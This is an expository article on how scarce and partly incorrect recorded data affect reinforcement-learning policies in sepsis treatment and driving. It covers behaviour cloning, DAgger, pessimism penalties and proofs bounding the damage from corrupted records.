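# How scarce and partly incorrect training data affect policies learned by reinforcement learning

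## Policies learned from recorded data, and how the records can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from a numerical score of their results. The program learns a policy, a rule that maps the current situation to an action and is usually a trained neural network. In the standard method, the program tries actions, observes the results and adjusts the policy. Doctors and road users would mostly not tolerate this trial and error, so engineers often train policies on records of what doctors and drivers did. These records contain few examples of some situations, and some of their entries are false. Both faults can change what the policy does, through different mechanisms.

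### The parts of a recorded decision

Suppose an intensive-care patient's blood pressure has dropped during sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The state is the information about the patient at that moment: blood pressure, oxygen saturation, laboratory results and current drugs. The action is the treatment decision, here a dose of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. The reward is a number that scores the patient's outcome. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes sepsis research in which the reward comes only at the end of the patient's record: +100 for survival and −100 for death.

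For a car nearing a junction, the state includes its speed and position, the traffic around it and the colour of the signal. The action is how much the car brakes or steers. The reward might combine progress along the route with penalties for collisions and for running a red light. In either setting, a record consists of the state, the action, the reward and the next state.

The result of a dose may not show for days, so most methods also need a value function, or Q-function. Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. If the estimates are good, the policy can pick the action with the highest Q in each state.

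### Learning from the records

Behaviour cloning is the simplest approach. The developer ignores the reward and trains the policy to predict the recorded action from the recorded state, much as one trains an image classifier to predict a label. The resulting policy is at best about as good as the behaviour policy, the term for whoever or whatever made the recorded decisions. It reproduces bad habits along with good ones, because the training doesn't distinguish doses that helped from doses that harmed.

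*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the task as using a fixed set of records, including rewards, to find the policy that would earn the most reward when run, with no chance to try anything new during training. The policy is meant to do better than the people in the data, so the algorithm has to estimate what would have happened if they had acted differently. Levine and colleagues consider this the main difficulty. Supervised learning assumes that a model will face the same kind of data it trained on, but a policy that improves on the recorded behavior will face different situations.

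Temporal-difference learning is a common way to estimate the values. Instead of waiting for the end of the patient's stay, the algorithm revises its estimate from the next reward plus its current estimate of the next state's value. In Q-learning, a standard version, each record changes the estimate as follows:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[\,r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

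The learning rate, α, sets how far one record moves the estimate, and the discount factor, γ, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the current estimate for a dose is 40, the reward is 0, the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 60, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.99. The bracket comes to 59.4 − 40 = 19.4, and the estimate rises to 41.94. Now suppose the record holds the wrong next state, one where the best action has an estimated value of −20. The estimate falls to 34.02 instead, and further updates can carry this error back to the values of decisions made well before the false entry.

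Hospitals have little choice but to train policies on recorded data. Levine and colleagues argue that clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient, and that using a partly trained one is out of the question. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same argument about driving, where trial and error could endanger other road users. Developers of driverless cars can partly avoid this problem by training the policy in a simulator. Levine and colleagues took the popularity of simulators as a sign of how weak offline methods still were in 2020.

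### Scarce records

Data can be scarce because there are few records overall. More often, there are many records but almost none from the situations that matter. For example, a hospital may have records of thousands of severe sepsis cases but hardly any in which doctors withheld treatment, so the data provide little evidence about the effect of withholding it.

The gaps also depend on how sick the patient is. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) counted the data held on 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' scale of physical health, where a higher class means a sicker patient, had about five times as many days with laboratory results as patients in class 1. A researcher who keeps only the well-documented patients therefore gets a group that is sicker than the hospital's patients as a whole.

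### False records

Even a reward based on survival can be wrong, because databases miss deaths. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* (Carrigan, Whipple and colleagues, 2019) compared a database drawn from American cancer clinics with the National Death Index, which collects the states' death records. Of the 6,796 deaths in the index among patients with advanced lung cancer, the database lacked 639, about 9 per cent. Carrigan and colleagues judged that this had little effect on comparisons of survival between groups of patients. But a learning algorithm that counted everyone without a recorded death as a survivor would assign the survival reward of +100 to 639 courses of treatment that ended in death. Among patients whose race was recorded, black patients also made up a larger share of the missing deaths (13.7 per cent) than of the captured ones (8.2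 per cent).

Recorded actions can be much less accurate. *Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit* (Pham, Tachinardi and colleagues, 2026) compared the electronic record with what a researcher observed at the bedsides of 27 ventilated children. Ventilator settings matched almost perfectly, but continuous drug infusions matched only about 31 per cent of the time, and the median error rate for noradrenaline was 100 per cent. The study covered few patients in one unit and allowed up to 24 hours between the pump reading and the nearest entry, so some mismatches may be real changes of dose.

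*Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support* distinguishes clinical errors, where the patient receives a rate that the prescriber did not intend, from documentation errors, where the record shows a dose that the patient did not get. Its method uses infusion pump data to tell them apart. Of the two, only documentation errors put false records in the training data. An accurately recorded clinical error may even help a policy learn, since it shows the true result of an action that doctors seldom choose.

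States come from instruments, which have their own errors. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five models of fingertip oximeter, a clip-on device that estimates blood oxygen, on 903 intensive-care patients in England. On average, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin.

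Driving data have the same problem on a larger scale. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, examined more than 530,000 nine-second scenes released by the driverless-car company Waymo. They found that 71.7 per cent of the traffic-signal states were missing or unknown, and that some of the others were wrong. In one scene, several cars pull away from rest and cross the stop line under a light recorded as red. As recorded, the data implied a red-light running rate of 15.7 per cent. The rate fell to 2.9 per cent when Yan and colleagues inferred the signals from the movement of the cars. This overstates the improvement a little, because the method chooses signal colours partly so that few cars run a red light. Still, a policy cloned from the unrepaired data would train on many violations that no driver committed.

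Researchers can introduce a false next state when they prepare the data, even if staff at the bedside recorded everything correctly. Most algorithms used in medicine expect evenly spaced steps, but hospital entries come at irregular times, so researchers divide each stay into fixed windows. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) describes a scheme in which everything measured in one window forms the observation and the treatment in the next window forms the action. Suppose a nurse measures high blood sugar at 10:10 and raises the insulin at 10:20. With hourly windows, the processed data pair the insulin with the blood sugar from before ten o'clock, so the high reading that prompted the change looks like its result. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) found this reversal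 in more than 70 per cent of such pairs in real intensive-care data, and it was more frequent with wider windows.

Errors in the time stamps seem less serious. *Model-informed precision dosing of vancomycin in clinical practice* reports that, in observations on two hospital wards, 128 of 143 recorded dose times were within 15 minutes of the observed time, with occasional errors of up to 67 minutes. Such errors hardly matter for an antibiotic, but noradrenaline acts within minutes, so an error of an hour could make its effect appear in the record before the dose that caused it.

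Some entries are missing from the records. Raimann, König and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, asked nurses in a German university hospital to tick off every bolus (a single extra dose) on a paper checklist, and compared the totals with the digital record. The record held only 12 per cent of the expected boluses of noradrenaline and adrenaline, against 92 per cent for the sedative midazolam. The checklists date from 2023–24 and the digital data from earlier years, partly from the pandemic, so the comparison is between rates, not individual doses. Even a much smaller gap would matter, because when a patient's blood pressure rises after an unrecorded bolus, the algorithm attributes the rise to whatever action was recorded.

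The last kind of error can occur even when every recorded entry is correct. Suppose a doctor notices that a patient looks worse than the numbers suggest and gives more of the drug, and the patient dies. The drug appears to have done the harm because nobody recorded why the doctor gave more of it. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much this unrecorded judgement affects hospital data, using 669,452 patients in Boston. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, whether the test had been ordered was associated with survival over three years, regardless of the result. For 118 of the 174 tests in a further comparison, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did.

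### Random, systematic and adversarial errors

Whether errors are random or systematic matters as well as how many there are. Martin and colleagues report an oximeter's systematic error (its bias) separately from the random scatter of its readings (its precision). Random errors in a reward tend to cancel as records accumulate, but systematic errors remain. Ten times as many readings from the same oximeters would show the same difference between skin tones. The gaps in the Waymo data are also largely systematic, since the car's cameras capture only the lights that face its own approach.

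Adversarial errors are errors that someone introduces to do harm. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of annotators who deliberately assign high rewards to harmful answers from a language model. Theorists write ε for the corruption rate, the share of records that are wrong. In the ε-contamination model, those records can contain anything.

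All of these are faults in the training data. Yang and colleagues distinguish them from disturbances at run time, when a policy trained on clean data receives a false or manipulated input. A method that protects against one may not protect against the other, and much of the earlier work on "robust" offline methods addressed only run-time disturbances. A single device can cause both problems. If the same oximeters supply the training data and the live readings, a policy may partly learn to compensate for their bias, but it is unlikely to do so for a bias that varies with skin tone if the state does not include skin tone.

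### Coverage, pessimism and off-policy evaluation

Coverage is how well the records include the states and actions that a policy would encounter. Yang and colleagues measure it by dividing how often the policy would encounter a combination of state and action by how often that combination appears in the data. Coverage is good when this ratio stays below some moderate number for every combination. If a policy would choose a certain dose in 10 per cent of its decisions and the records contain it in 0.1 per cent, the ratio is 100. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the safety of offline learning depends on coverage.

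Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in the data and those the deployed policy encounters. Levine and colleagues attribute it to two causes. First, the policy acts differently from the people in the data and so reaches different states. Second, the search for the highest value favours actions whose values the algorithm has overestimated, often because it has few relevant records.

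The usual remedy for scarce data is pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of actions for which there is little evidence. Related methods force the policy to stay close to the recorded behaviour. Both make sense when the records are few but correct. Yang and colleagues point out that when some records are false, keeping the policy close to the data can make it reproduce the errors. A remedy for scarce data may therefore do little against incorrect data, or may make its effects worse.

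Off-policy evaluation uses old records to estimate how well a new policy would perform, without running it. One standard method, importance sampling, gives each patient's outcome a weight. For each recorded action, it divides the probability that the new policy would take that action by the probability that the doctors would, then multiplies these ratios together to get the patient's weight. Riachi and colleagues warn that this method has high variance. For example, if the new policy is twice as likely as the doctors to take each of 20 recorded actions, that patient's weight is 2²⁰, or about a million. The result can then depend mostly on a few patients, and a single false entry in their records can reverse it.

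### Deployment, and what the evidence can show

A policy counts as deployed here when it is used on real roads or real patients, whether it steers the car itself or advises a clinician who then acts. A good score in a simulator or on old records does not count. Deployed systems are seldom pure reinforcement learning. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* places offline methods on a continuum from behaviour cloning to reinforcement learning. Implicit Q-learning, a widely used method, is in the middle because it estimates values and then copies the recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones. Developers often add hand-written rules, such as a maximum dose or an emergency brake. Knowing that a product is labelled "reinforcement learning" is therefore little help in working out which component caused a failure.

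Medical research has seldom reached deployment. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in health care from 2016 to 2026. Three tested their policies prospectively on people, two tested them in a simulator, and the other 45 used only old records.

Much of what follows therefore rests on indirect evidence. A proof sets an upper limit on the damage for every dataset that meets its assumptions, but hospital data may not meet them. Researchers who corrupt clean data on purpose know which records are false and can isolate a cause, but they design the errors themselves and often test on simulated robots. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions determine which situations it faces next, so the test can catch mistakes that compound, to the extent that the simulator is realistic.

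Vehicle recalls and investigations provide evidence from real roads, but outsiders can rarely trace a crash to particular training records. Re-analysis of hospital data can show that a policy relies on an artefact, but not how patients would have fared under that policy. Simulated patients can show this only for the physiology included in the simulator. Trials with clinicians and patients measure the outcome directly, but a trial that finds no benefit does not show whether the records, the algorithm or the clinicians' use of the advice was at fault.

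## Proofs about scarce data: why a policy errs where it has few examples

### Mistakes that compound

A policy cloned from good drivers has few examples of a car about to leave its lane, because good drivers seldom let that happen. A small steering error can therefore take the policy into states that its training data hardly cover, where it is more likely to err again. Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues (2021) found in *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving* that a policy cloned from human highway driving drifted out of its lane within a few seconds in simulation.

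Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the extra cost of such errors, and the limit grows with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a task takes T decisions, each costing between 0 and 1. In the states that the expert visits, the policy departs from the expert's choice with an average probability of p. Until its first mistake, the policy passes through the same states as the expert would, so the chance that it makes a mistake at some point is at most Tp. In the worst case it never recovers and pays the full cost on every remaining step, which comes to at most T. Multiplying the two gives

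$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 p$$

where J is the expected total cost, π̂ is the cloned policy and π* is the expert. If p is 1 in 1,000, the extra cost is at most 10 over 100 decisions and at most 40 over 200. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the corresponding figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Some tasks do show this growth. *Imitation Learning* (Vodrahalli, 2017) describes a game with two buttons, 0 and 1, in which each round shows the player a picture of one of these digits. In the first round, the correct button is the digit in the picture. After that, the correct button matches the picture if the previous correct answer was 0, and is the opposite one if it was 1. The expert never errs, so the clone learns to treat its own last press as the previous correct answer. After one slip, this rule gives the wrong button in every round until a second slip cancels the first. *A Reduction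 of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a formula for such tasks. With a slip rate of 1 in 1,000, it gives an average of 4.7 wrong answers in 100 rounds and 17.7 in 200.

### Training on the policy's own mistakes

Most tasks allow some recovery. Ross and colleagues let u be the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small for a slight swerve on an empty road, but could be as large as T for an overdose that destroys a patient's kidneys. They prove that if a policy errs with probability p in the states that it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uTp. When u stays small, the extra cost grows at most in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square.

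To get a low error rate in those states, the policy has to train on them. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), does this as follows:

1. Train a policy to copy the expert's recorded actions.
2. Run that policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and return to step 2.

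If each round includes enough runs, then after roughly uT rounds at least one of the policies has an extra cost of about uTp plus a constant, where p is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected so far. DAgger therefore can't help if no policy of the chosen type can copy the expert in those states. With only a few runs per round, the proof requires about u²T² rounds.

In practice far fewer were enough. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track with no barriers. Adding more laps by the human expert didn't make the cloned policy fall off less often, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, which added about 1,000 examples per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The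 expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its examples never showed how to get free. In both games the total number of examples mattered less than whether they included the states that followed a mistake.

DAgger requires running a partly trained policy, which Levine and colleagues rule out for patients. It also requires an expert who can say what they would have done in a situation they did not create.

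### Long tasks and continuous actions

Part of the quadratic growth comes from measuring errors one step at a time. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) credits Foster and colleagues (2024) with showing that a longer task may do no harm if training minimises the log loss, a penalty for giving the expert's action a low probability.

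The growth can be slower. Suppose, for example, that the expert always acts the same way in a given state and that the expert's policy is among a million candidates. The developer picks any candidate that reproduces 1,000 complete demonstrations exactly. With 95 per cent confidence, that candidate will depart from the expert in at most 1.7 per cent of new runs, however long the runs are. A departure adds at most T to the cost of a run, so the average extra cost is at most 0.017T. Plain cloning can therefore do much better than the 2010 bound suggests when the policy chooses among a few discrete actions.

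This argument relies on the policy matching the expert's action exactly, which is possible for the buttons in a game but not for a steering angle. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which the average error falls to 1/n after n demonstrations, yet the learned action almost never equals the expert's exactly. The share of mismatches therefore stays at 100 per cent, and a bound based on it is useless.

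They then prove that the small differences can grow exponentially even in a stable system, where the effect of any disturbance fades quickly if nobody intervenes. The result applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current state and whose random variation, if any, is the same in every state. For some stable systems, such a policy's error in use exceeds the best achievable error on the expert's data by a factor that grows as 1.05^H, where H is the number of steps. Leaving constants aside, that factor is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200, unless the error reaches a ceiling first. The bound covers any method that learns only from the expert's records, including offline reinforcement learning, even if the method is given the rewards.

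The records don't show how the system reacts when it is off course. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a single number x, the deviation from the expert's path. Suppose each step multiplies x by either 1.1 or −1.1, and the learner doesn't know which. If the multiplier is 1.1, subtracting 1.1x removes the deviation at once. If it is −1.1, the same correction leaves −2.2x, so the deviation more than doubles at every step. An expert who never deviates keeps x at zero, which provides no evidence about the sign. The deviation in this toy example would grow even without a correction, whereas the systems in the main proof would settle if left alone, and copying the expert makes one of them unstable.

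If the system itself is unstable, the factor can be 2^H, and no choice of policy or training method avoids it. Plain cloning works if its training error is already small and the expert's data are well spread, for instance because random disturbances keep pushing the system slightly off course and the expert keeps correcting it. Its error in use then grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

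Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on one of their difficult systems. During training, the cloned policy's error on held-out expert data fell while its error when controlling the system rose. Policies that committed to several actions at a time avoided the exponential growth in error. These systems were built to be hard, and errors may grow less in real cars. But a developer who checks a policy only against held-out records could miss this failure.

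### Picking the highest of many estimates

A policy that chooses actions by their estimated value also tends to choose actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose doctors have tried 25 treatments on 100 patients each, and the true survival rate is 80 per cent for all of them. The standard error of each estimate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. Some treatments will look better than they are by chance. On average, the highest of 25 independent, normally distributed errors is nearly two standard errors above zero, so the best-looking treatment appears to have a survival rate of about 88 per cent, roughly 8 points too high, even though each treatment's estimate is correct on average.

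This choice harms no patient, since the treatments are equally good. Patients can be harmed when some treatments are worse and have few records. Suppose one treatment has a well-established survival rate of 80 per cent, and doctors have tried ten others, each with a true survival rate of 60 per cent, on four patients each. The chance that all four patients survive is 0.6⁴, or 13 per cent, for any one of the ten, and about 75 per cent for at least one of them. So about three times out of four, a policy that picks the highest estimate replaces the good treatment with one whose survival rate is 20 points lower.

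In Q-learning this error spreads to earlier decisions, just as an error from a false record does. An estimate that is 8 points too high in one state raises the estimated value of the action that led there, even if the records of that action are plentiful and accurate. Taking the maximum at the earlier step can add another overestimate.

### Values for actions that nobody took

A value function trained as a neural network or a regression gives an estimate for every action, including those absent from the records. Suppose patients received doses of 1, 2 and 3 units, with survival rates of 70, 75 and 80 per cent. A straight line through these points predicts 95 per cent survival at 6 units. If the drug is toxic above 4 units, the policy will choose a dangerous dose because its estimated survival rate is so high.

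Even with 10,000 patients at each recorded dose, the line would be more precise but the prediction for 7 units would be just as wrong. A program that learned by trial and error would eventually try the high dose and lower its estimate after seeing the result. In offline learning, nothing corrects the estimate, and updates can spread the error to the estimates for actions that are in the data.

### Pessimism, step by step

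Pessimism reduces all these errors in estimated value by subtracting from each estimate a penalty that grows as the evidence shrinks. A simple penalty is 1/√n, where n is the number of patients who received the treatment. Suppose 78 per cent of 400 patients survived with one treatment and all four patients survived with another. The penalties are 1/√400 = 0.05 and 1/√4 = 0.5, or 5 and 50 percentage points. The first treatment scores 78 − 5 = 73 and the second scores 100 − 50 = 50, so the policy picks the first.

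The proof that this works is short. Write μ(a) for the true survival rate of treatment a, μ̂(a) for the estimate and b(a) for the penalty, and suppose that every estimate is within its penalty of the truth. The policy picks the treatment â with the highest value of μ̂ − b. Then, for any other treatment a,

$$\mu(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(\hat a) - b(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(a) - b(a) \;\ge\; \mu(a) - 2b(a)$$

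The first and last steps hold because each estimate is within its penalty of the true value, and the middle one holds because â has the highest score. The chosen treatment can therefore be worse than treatment a by at most twice a's penalty. Compared with the treatment given to 400 patients, the loss is at most 10 points, however many badly documented treatments are on the list. Without the penalty, a single badly documented treatment could make the loss much larger.

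With a penalty of 1/√n, the estimate for any one treatment exceeds the truth by more than the penalty at most 14 per cent of the time. That is too often when comparing many treatments. For the guarantee to hold with 95 per cent confidence across 25 treatments, the penalty must be about 1.8/√n. The table adds a third treatment, given to 50 patients, to show the effect of the larger penalty.

| Patients | Observed survival | Score with penalty 1/√n | Score with penalty 1.8/√n |
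|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 78% | 73 | 69 |
| 50 | 90% | 76 | 65 |
| 4 | 100% | 50 | 10 |

The treatment with 50 patients scores highest under the smaller penalty, and the one with 400 does under the larger penalty. The treatment with four patients does not score highest under either penalty.

For a series of decisions, the algorithm has to apply the penalty at every step. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) analyses a method that starts with the last decision and works backwards. At each step, the method estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts the penalty, and limits the result to the range of possible values. It then picks the action with the highest score and uses that score as the value of the state when it evaluates the preceding step. Because the penalties accumulate, an operation with thousands of records can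 still get a low score if it leads to complications that doctors have seldom treated.

### How many records are enough

Coverage is partial when the data include the states and actions of some policies but not of others. Zhang and colleagues analyse this case for clean data, assuming that rewards and the probabilities of the next states are linear functions of d known features. Their guarantee limits how far the learned policy can fall short of any policy that the data cover well, whether or not that policy is the best possible. For a task of fixed length, the limit is of the order of d^(3/2)/√N, where N is the number of records. Halving it therefore takes four times as many records, and keeping it the same with twice as many features takes eight times as many.

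Without a penalty, their guarantee requires the data to cover every combination of features, and it weakens as the worst-covered combination becomes rarer. A gap in the data can then invalidate the guarantee even if no sensible policy would encounter the missing combinations. Both guarantees depend on the linear assumption. In the dose example, three recorded doses are enough to determine a straight line, so a method that assumed a linear relationship would treat the prediction for 7 units as fairly well supported.

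Every method also needs a minimum number of records to tell which of two treatments is better. A conventional trial (with a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference) needs about 900 patients on each treatment to tell a survival rate of 85 per cent from one of 80 per cent. If doctors gave the better treatment to one patient in 100, the hospital would need about 90,000 records. In general, the number required is inversely proportional to how often doctors choose the better action and to the square of the difference in outcome. The penalty only stops the policy from acting on a difference that the records are too few to establish, and doesn't reduce the number required.

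Long tasks can need far more demonstrations. In some of the unstable systems that Simchowitz and colleagues study, the lowest achievable training error falls as 1/n with n demonstrations, while the error in use doubles with every step. Each additional step therefore doubles the number of demonstrations needed to keep the error in use below a fixed small level.

### Where pessimism doesn't help

When all actions have equally few records, they get the same penalty, so their ranking doesn't change. For the 25 treatments, a penalty of 1/√100 lowers the highest estimate from 88 to 78 per cent. This is much closer to the true 80, but the policy still picks the treatment whose patients were luckiest.

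A pessimistic policy also can't find a good action that nobody recorded. Suppose every treatment in the data has a survival rate of about 60 per cent and an untried drug would save 90 per cent of patients. With n = 0 the penalty is unlimited, so the policy never chooses the drug. The guarantee still holds, but it only ensures that the policy does nearly as well as the best recorded treatment. An offline policy will also keep rejecting a better treatment that doctors have tried on four patients, until someone else collects more data.

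A treatment gets the same small penalty whether its four hundred records are false or correct. Zhang and colleagues prove that when a fixed share of the records is false, some error can remain no matter how many records there are.

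## Proofs about wrong records: how much damage a given share of errors can do

### How one wrong record travels

Suppose an algorithm estimates the value of an action by averaging five records, and the reward in one of them is 10 too high. The estimate is then too high by 10/5 = 2. If the action comes three steps after an earlier decision and the discount factor is 0.9, the estimated value of that decision rises by 2 × 0.9³, or about 1.46. With 500 records instead of five, it would rise by only about 0.015.

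The figure of 1.46 assumes that the earlier decision always leads to this state and that the policy would take the misjudged action there. If the decision leads there half the time, the rise is 0.73. The sign of the error also matters, because Q-learning uses only the highest value in each state. Suppose the misjudged action is really worth 49 and the best alternative is worth 50. An error of +2 raises its estimate to 51, so the policy picks the worse action and the state looks better than it is. An error of −2 has no effect, because the policy would have picked the alternative anyway.

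### A limit that no method can beat

In the ε-contamination model of Zhang and colleagues, an adversary inspects N clean records and replaces any εN of them with records containing any state, action, reward and next state. The learner sees only the resulting data. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every method falls short of the best policy by at least a constant times dHε, written Ω(dHε), where d is the number of features and H is the number of decisions in the task.

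The proof is easiest to follow when every combination of state and action has its own feature, so that d is the number of combinations. Suppose 10,000 records cover 100 combinations. The average is 100 records per combination, so at least one combination has 100 or fewer. If an adversary can falsify 1 per cent of the records, that is 100 records, which is enough to falsify every record of that combination.

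In one possible world, action A gives an average reward of 0.5 and every other action gives 0, including the rarely recorded action B. In a second world, A still averages 0.5 but B always gives 1. If the adversary changes all of B's recorded rewards to 0 in the second world, the records from the two worlds look the same. A learner that picks A then loses 0.5 per decision in the second world, and a learner that picks B loses 0.5 per decision in the first. Tossing a coin to choose between A and B loses 0.25 on average in both, and no other rule has a smaller worst-case loss. Zhang and colleagues put these actions in states that the policy can't leave, so the loss recurs over a large part of the task, which gives the factor H.

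If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, the adversary can control 10 of the 100 records for B and shift B's average reward by 0.1. An overall error rate of ε can therefore become a rate of dε for one combination, and once d reaches 1/ε, there is no useful guarantee in the worst case. This holds even if the adversary changes only rewards, and even if the learner decides how often to record each combination, because spreading the records evenly still leaves only 100 for each.

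Ordinary supervised learning does not have this problem to the same degree. It has robust methods whose error doesn't grow with the number of features. A classifier also faces the same mix of cases in use as in training, so if all the labels are false for one of 100 equally common kinds of image, it errs on about 1 per cent of images. But a policy chooses its own actions, so if one action out of 100 looks better than it is, the policy may take it every time.

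### What robust regression can guarantee

Zhang and colleagues' method, robust least-squares value iteration, works backwards from the last decision, like the method for clean data described earlier. It estimates the values by robust regression, which limits the influence of any small group of records, for instance by discarding those that fit worst. It also splits the records at random into H groups, one per decision, so that the errors in the value estimate for one decision are independent of the records used for the decision before it.

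If the data cover every combination of features, the method needs no penalty for scarce evidence. Its loss is then, up to constants, at most

$$\frac{C}{\xi\sqrt{N}} \;+\; \frac{(\sigma+H)H^2\varepsilon}{\xi}$$

where σ measures the random variation in rewards and C depends on H, d and σ. The symbol ξ measures coverage. When each combination has its own feature, it is the share of the records that belong to the rarest combination.

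The first term shrinks as records accumulate, but the second doesn't contain N, so if the share of false records stays the same, even infinite data leave a gap in the guarantee. The lower bound shows that some such gap is unavoidable. Both terms grow as ξ falls, so poor coverage worsens the damage from false records. If ε exceeds ξ, the bound guarantees nothing, because the adversary can replace every record of the rarest combination.

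Even with the best possible coverage, ξ is at most 1/d, so the second term is of the order of H³dε. This matches the lower bound in d and ε but is larger by a factor of H², which is 400 for a task of 20 decisions. If the reward for each decision is at most 1, the total loss in such a task can't exceed 20. With 100 features, and leaving constants aside, the guarantee is therefore informative only when fewer than one record in 40,000 is false. The real limit may be much better, but the proofs don't establish this.

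### When nobody knows the error rate

When the data has gaps in coverage, the method again needs a penalty, which has to allow for false records as well as scarce ones. When each combination has its own feature, the part that allows for false records is proportional to √(ε/ν), where ε is the error rate and ν is the combination's share of the data. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a treatment with 10 per cent of the records gets a penalty of 0.1 and one with 0.1 per cent gets a penalty of 1, before scaling. Unlike the 1/√n penalty, this part doesn't shrink when the hospital collects more records in the same proportions. The part of the loss due to false records grows with √ε, so reducing the error rate to a quarter only halves it.

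To calculate the penalty, the developer has to know ε or a reliable upper limit for it. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this requirement. Suppose 10,000 patients had one of two treatments. Half of the 9,900 on the standard treatment survived, as did all 100 on a new drug. If the records are clean, the new drug is much better. But if 1 per cent of the records may be false, all 100 patients on the drug may have died and someone may have changed their records.

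A method that finds the best treatment when the data are clean has to choose the new drug here. In the second case, that choice lowers the survival rate from 50 per cent to zero. A method that always allows for 1 per cent of false records would avoid this harm, but would also reject the drug when it saves everyone. Data on a million patients in the same proportions wouldn't show which case is true, since errors in 1 per cent of the records could still falsify every outcome on the drug. A learner that could experiment would give the drug to more patients.

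The damage is smaller when the new drug has more than the minimum number of records. If 10 per cent of patients had received it, an adversary who controls 1 per cent of all records could make a true survival rate of 45 per cent look like 55 per cent. Choosing the drug would lower survival by 5 points, from 50 per cent with the standard treatment to 45 per cent. Developers can estimate ε only by using information from outside the dataset, for example by comparing a sample of records with a more reliable source, as Carrigan and colleagues did with the National Death Index.

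### Giving isolated records less weight

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adds up the sizes of the errors instead of counting the false records. A record's error is the amount by which the corruption shifts the expected reward plus the value of the next state. The total is called the cumulative corruption, ζ. One record that is wrong by 1 therefore counts the same as 100 records that are each wrong by 0.01.

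Their method, uncertainty weighting, gives less weight to records that few others resemble. Ordinary regression minimises the sum of the squared errors. Ye and colleagues first divide each squared error by

$$\sigma_i^2=\max\left(1,\frac{u_i}{\alpha}\right)$$

where u_i is the uncertainty of record i and α is a setting that the developer chooses. (This σ is unrelated to the variation in rewards above.) The uncertainty compares how far two candidate value functions can disagree about this record with how far they disagree about the whole dataset. It depends on the weights of the other records, so the algorithm starts with equal weights and recalculates them until they change little.

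Suppose each combination has its own estimate and α is 0.1. Ignoring a small stabilising term, each record keeps its full weight if a treatment has 400 records, but the ideal weight is 1/25 if it has only four. The average of the four stays the same because their weights are equal, but they count as weaker evidence, so the penalty becomes five times as large. When a neural network fits all the records together, the low weights also limit how much a few odd records can change its estimates elsewhere. Correct records of a rare treatment lose just as much weight as false ones.

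For linear models with well-spread data, Ye and colleagues prove that the loss is at most of the order of

$$\frac{Hd^{3/2}}{\sqrt n}+\frac{d\zeta}{n}$$

where n is the number of complete runs, such as patient stays, and the rewards in a run add up to at most 1. They also prove that no method can improve on the order of the second term. With 10,000 runs and a total corruption of 100, both ζ/n and 1/√n are 0.01. Apart from the factors in H and d, the corruption then costs no more than ordinary sampling error. But if a fixed share of the records is badly wrong, ζ grows in step with n and the second term stops shrinking.

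The proof requires the developer to know ζ to set α. When ζ is unknown, Ye and colleagues suggest setting α in proportion to 1/√n, which works as long as ζ grows no faster than √n. In their experiments, they tuned α. Tuning is practical with simulated robots, but a hospital can't try out several policies on patients to find the best α.

### More features than records

These bounds grow with the number of features, so they guarantee nothing useful when a dataset has more features than records. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where only s of the d features affect the rewards and next states, and nobody knows which. An adversary can falsify a share ε of complete runs.

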